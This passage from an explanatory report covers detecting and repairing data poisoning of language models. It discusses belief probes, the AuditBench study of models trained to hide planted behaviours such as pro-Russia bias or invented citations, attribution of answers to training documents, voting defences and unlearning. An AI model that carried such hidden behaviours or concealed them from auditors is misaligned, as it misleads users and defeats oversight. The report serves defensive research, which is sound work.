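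If the auditor doesn't know what an adversary targeted, testing facts at random is very unlikely to find it. A random sample of 10,000 facts from ten million has a 0.1% chance of including any particular one. The auditor can do better by starting with facts that could kill someone if the model got them wrong, and with subjects on which propagandists are already active. Suspicious clusters in the corpus, such as an obscure claim that keeps gaining new sources, can suggest more facts to test. The auditor can also put a very large set of questions to the old and new models automatically and examine only the answers that changed. None of these methods will reveal behaviour that needs a trigger, unless a question happens to contain the trigger.

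### Reading a model's internal state

An auditor with access to the weights can also train a probe on the model's internal activity, using statements known to be true or false. The auditor can then use the probe to classify the statements they want to check.

A probe can classify a planted falsehood as true, as happened with most of the planted claims in *Believe It or Not*, so it can't replace a reliable source of facts. Probes are probably most useful for comparing models. If a probe fitted to last year's model classifies a statement as false, and one fitted to this year's model classifies it as true, the statement deserves a closer look. Churina and colleagues found that poisoned answers tended to take over late in a model's layers. This might be another sign of poisoning, but ordinary facts may show the same pattern.

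Researchers also dispute whether such readings measure belief at all. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) examine methods meant to detect when an AI system is deliberately misleading people. To test such a method, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and the labels depend on what the model believes. Smith and colleagues argue that determining what a model believes is difficult at best and that, for current language models, there may be no definite answer.

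Smith and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of interpreting a model's behaviour with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. The dog may understand that it is fooling its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Researchers can investigate by changing the situation, for instance by having the owner look sceptical. Similarly, a model that contradicts something it said in another conversation might be playing a role, or the new prompt might have changed what it treats as true. Smith and colleagues show that prompts sometimes appear to change what a model treats as true.

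Even a perfect deception detector would be of little use against false content. Smith and colleagues distinguish deception from being mistaken, and a model that learned from a false page is mistaken. An auditor looking for poisoned facts can avoid part of the dispute by asking a narrower question, such as whether the model plans routes as if the bridge were closed. The auditor must still work out what a probe is detecting. It may respond to how plausible a statement sounds, or to the wording of the documents behind it, so the auditor should first test it on harmless falsehoods planted for the purpose.

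### Automated auditors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of searching for an unknown target. The researchers gave each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from 40,000 documents describing it. The researchers then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train each model not to disclose its behaviour when asked. The models cover every combination of behaviour, teaching method and concealment method.

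The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool. The table shows some of the overall results.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
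| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from Petri, an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus answers with the model's internal activity pushed towards "honesty" | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus answers whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus messages the model wrote when prompted to continue as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus the model's continuations of varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

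In the three most successful setups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and the auditor read the results. When the auditor wrote its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat, partly because it often did not use the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the auditor never used it.

Plain-text continuation worked especially well on models trained on documents. With it, the auditor found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs with the weaker concealment and 82.6% with the stronger. A model trained on many documents about one subject may produce similar text when it continues an unrelated opening, which gives the auditor a lead. Tools that read internal activity helped less. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and on models with the stronger concealment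 they did slightly worse than chat alone. The hardest models to audit were trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% on these models, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The result for document-trained models is encouraging because false content also reaches a model through documents. But those models were trained on 40,000 documents about one subject in a short separate run. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than more gradual training would, and a few hundred pages scattered through pretraining would presumably leave fainter ones. A false claim about one bridge is also likely to be much harder to find than a habit that affects many conversations.

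All 56 models had something to find, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would flag a clean model. Such false alarms can be common. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models directly, a judge reported a problem in every test of models with a planted preference, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The method worked much less well when the preference needed a trigger.

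### Tracing an answer to documents

Once an audit has found a false answer, the developer will want to know which documents taught it. Training-data attribution tries to estimate this without retraining the model. Most methods use some version of the influence formula. For a training document *d* and a query *q*, meaning a question together with the answer the model gave,

*I*(*d*, *q*) = −∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

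Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇*L* contains, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training on a document moves the weights against its gradient. If the document's gradient and the query's gradient point in similar directions, that step also makes the answer more likely, and *I* is negative because the loss on the query falls. If the gradients are unrelated, *I* is close to zero. The Hessian matrix *H* describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for the weights moving further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

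In a model with only one weight, if the gradient for the answer "Mill Bridge is closed" is 0.4, the gradient for a planted page is 0.5, and *H* is 2, then *I* = −0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = −0.1, so the page supports the answer. A page saying that the bridge is open might have a gradient of −0.5, which gives *I* = +0.1.

This is much harder for a real model. With 8 billion weights, *H* would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and scaled all the gradients to the same magnitude so that long passages wouldn't dominate. They applied this method, TrackStar, to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its pretraining corpus, about 160 billion tokens.

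One experiment compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search, and with a search based on embeddings, using 5,415 facts. The first measure was how often the top ten passages included one that stated the fact. The second was how much the probability of the answer rose when the model was trained for one more step on each retrieved passage.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
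|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Embedding search | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that influenced the model's answers. These are often different passages. For example, a model may answer that someone speaks English because many passages make "English" a likely answer, even if none of them mentions that person. Chang and colleagues found that the two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models and those trained for longer.

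This makes errors harder to trace. The researchers looked for the origin of the model's wrong answers to 1,592 questions. The top ten passages included one that stated the model's answer in only 28.5% of cases, and many of those answers were actually correct alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor instead of a comedian. Most of the other errors looked like guesses from partial information. A developer who traces a false answer may therefore find no false document, either because the method missed it or because the model guessed.

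Attribution methods have also had trouble with repeated claims. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it recovered less than 10%. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. An adversary would normally repeat a false claim in many differently worded documents.

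Yu and colleagues found that only a few words in a document carry the evidence, and that standard methods dilute it by averaging over the whole text. The usual loss dilutes it further by multiplying each word's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. If a model predicts "closed" with 99% confidence, that word keeps only a hundredth of its weight in the score, even though it matters most. Using a loss without that factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring words raised one simple method's recovery rate from 1% to 100% on a dataset with 50 documents per fact. Across six methods, the average gains were between 35 and 72 percentage points. The tests used short answers and a small fine-tuning set, so they don't show how well these changes work on a full pretraining corpus.

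Keyword search also did well in these tests, because each invented fact had a distinctive name. It works less well when documents share a subject but only some contain the answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models further on an invented encyclopedia and included near-copies of articles with the crucial facts removed. Their ranking method scored 52.2 out of 100 for finding supporting documents in the top ten, compared with 37.3 for the best ordinary search method. The method looks for documents that support an answer, but those documents didn't necessarily cause the model to give it.

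Poisoned examples can be much easier to find in small fine-tuning sets. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports that a method based on the model's internal activity identified them with nearly 100% precision, while gradient methods did poorly. But the poison made up 5% of the 5,000 examples, and every poisoned example contained the same trigger.

Storage is also an obstacle for large corpora. The TrackStar index took 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens. At the same density, an index of the 4.51 trillion crawled tokens in Olmo 3's final mix would take about 2,500 terabytes. An approach that uses fewer resources is to find candidate pages with keyword and embedding searches, then compute influence only for those.

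### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned examples without finding them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the developer assigns each training example by its hash to one of, say, 100 parts, and trains a separate model on each part. All 100 models answer each question, and the developer uses the most common answer. Because the assignment depends only on the example itself, adding a poisoned example changes only one of the 100 parts.

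Suppose 70 models say that Mill Bridge is open and 30 say that it is closed. In the worst case, every corrupted part switches one vote from "open" to "closed", which reduces the lead of 40 by two. After 19 switches, "open" still wins by 51 to 49. After 20 the vote is tied. In general, an answer with *V*₁ votes is safe from *k* corrupted parts if the runner-up has *V*₂ votes and

*V*₁ − *V*₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1

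Here 40 ≥ 39, so *k* = 19, or 20 if the tie-breaking rule favours "open". The guarantee holds whatever form the poison takes, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers triggers.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on small image datasets. On handwritten digits, they could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, the equivalent guarantee covered only nine inserted images. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted voting to text, where changing one word affects every word after it. Their method can also guarantee that an attack below a certain size can't make the model produce a particular harmful phrase, even if other wording changes. In practical tests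 with triggers, it cut the attack's success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. They protected only post-training data, and running so many models made answers slow.

The voting method is impractical for large-scale pretraining. If Olmo 3's crawled tokens were split among 100 models, each would learn from about 45 billion, enough for a model with about 2.3 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Giving every model a full-sized corpus would take 100 times as much text, which nobody has, and 100 times as much training. Every answer would then require running 100 large models. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a model needs *n* clean examples to learn an answer and the dataset has *N*, voting can tolerate roughly *N*/*n* poisoned ones. When a model needs most of the corpus to perform well, *N*/*n* is close to one.

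The guarantee also covers too few poisoned documents for the attacks that matter here. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that voting defences assume poisoned examples are few compared with the whole dataset, but the guarantee depends on how many parts of the dataset they reach. If a hash assigned documents to 100 parts, 250 poisoned documents would reach about 92 of them. To guarantee an answer against all 250, that answer would need a lead of at least 501 votes, which requires 501 models even if they all agree.

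Obscure facts are the least protected. If 40 pages say that the bridge is open and 250 say that it is closed, about 61 of the 100 models will have been trained on only the false version. Putting all the sites with one owner into the same part would help against a network of sites, but not against comments spread over other people's pages.

### Repairing a model

The most thorough repair is to remove the false documents and retrain, but its effect depends on how many of them the developer finds. With 250 false pages about the bridge and 40 true ones, a model that reproduced the frequencies in its data would answer falsely 86% of the time. Removing 90% of the false pages would lower that only to 38%, and getting below 10% would require finding all but four.

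Yu and colleagues tested whether removing training documents makes a model forget ordinary facts. On an existing benchmark, they removed the documents that each attribution method ranked highest, retrained the model and tested its knowledge again. When they removed the most documents, choosing them with the standard version of EK-FAC reduced accuracy by 30%, and choosing them with their improved version reduced it by 46%. Removing these documents can therefore make a model forget, but even the best method left some of the knowledge in place.

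Retraining a frontier model to remove one false claim would be extremely expensive, and going back to an earlier checkpoint seldom helps. If 250 poisoned documents are spread randomly through training, the first will appear, on average, after 0.4% of the run, so a developer who wanted a checkpoint free of all of them would have to repeat almost all the training. For most falsehoods, the realistic choice is to remove the documents from the next model's corpus and patch the current model.

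Corrective training, the obvious fix, has had mixed results. It nearly removed the language-switching behavior that Souly and colleagues had planted, but Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models could state the true capitals and still failed at the game that used them. This suggests that developers should mix corrections with varied text that uses the fact, instead of training the model repeatedly on one sentence.

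Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a finished model, for example by training it to give the false answer a low probability. This may suppress the answer without erasing the underlying knowledge. A developer could also train the model on true documents that contradict the falsehood. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* mentions work that used contradicting documents to unlearn dangerous knowledge, though those documents contained plausible falsehoods. Editing a fact directly into the weights is quicker, but it worked poorly for planting false facts in *Believe It or Not*, so it may restore true ones just as shallowly.

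There is little evidence on whether a corrected falsehood comes back. Training on unrelated text didn't remove Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals, but nobody had corrected those models first. None of the experiments described here corrected a model, trained it further on other material and then tested for the original claim. A developer could check for this with little extra work by repeating the belief audit after every later stage of training.

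The repeat audit needs questions that were not used in the repair, because a model trained on the auditor's questions about Mill Bridge may answer all of them correctly and still send the lorry on a detour. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* raises a similar concern about a model that was rewarded for acting on a supplied fact without citing the prompt as its source. The paper warns that the model's high scores afterwards may not reflect what it had absorbed.
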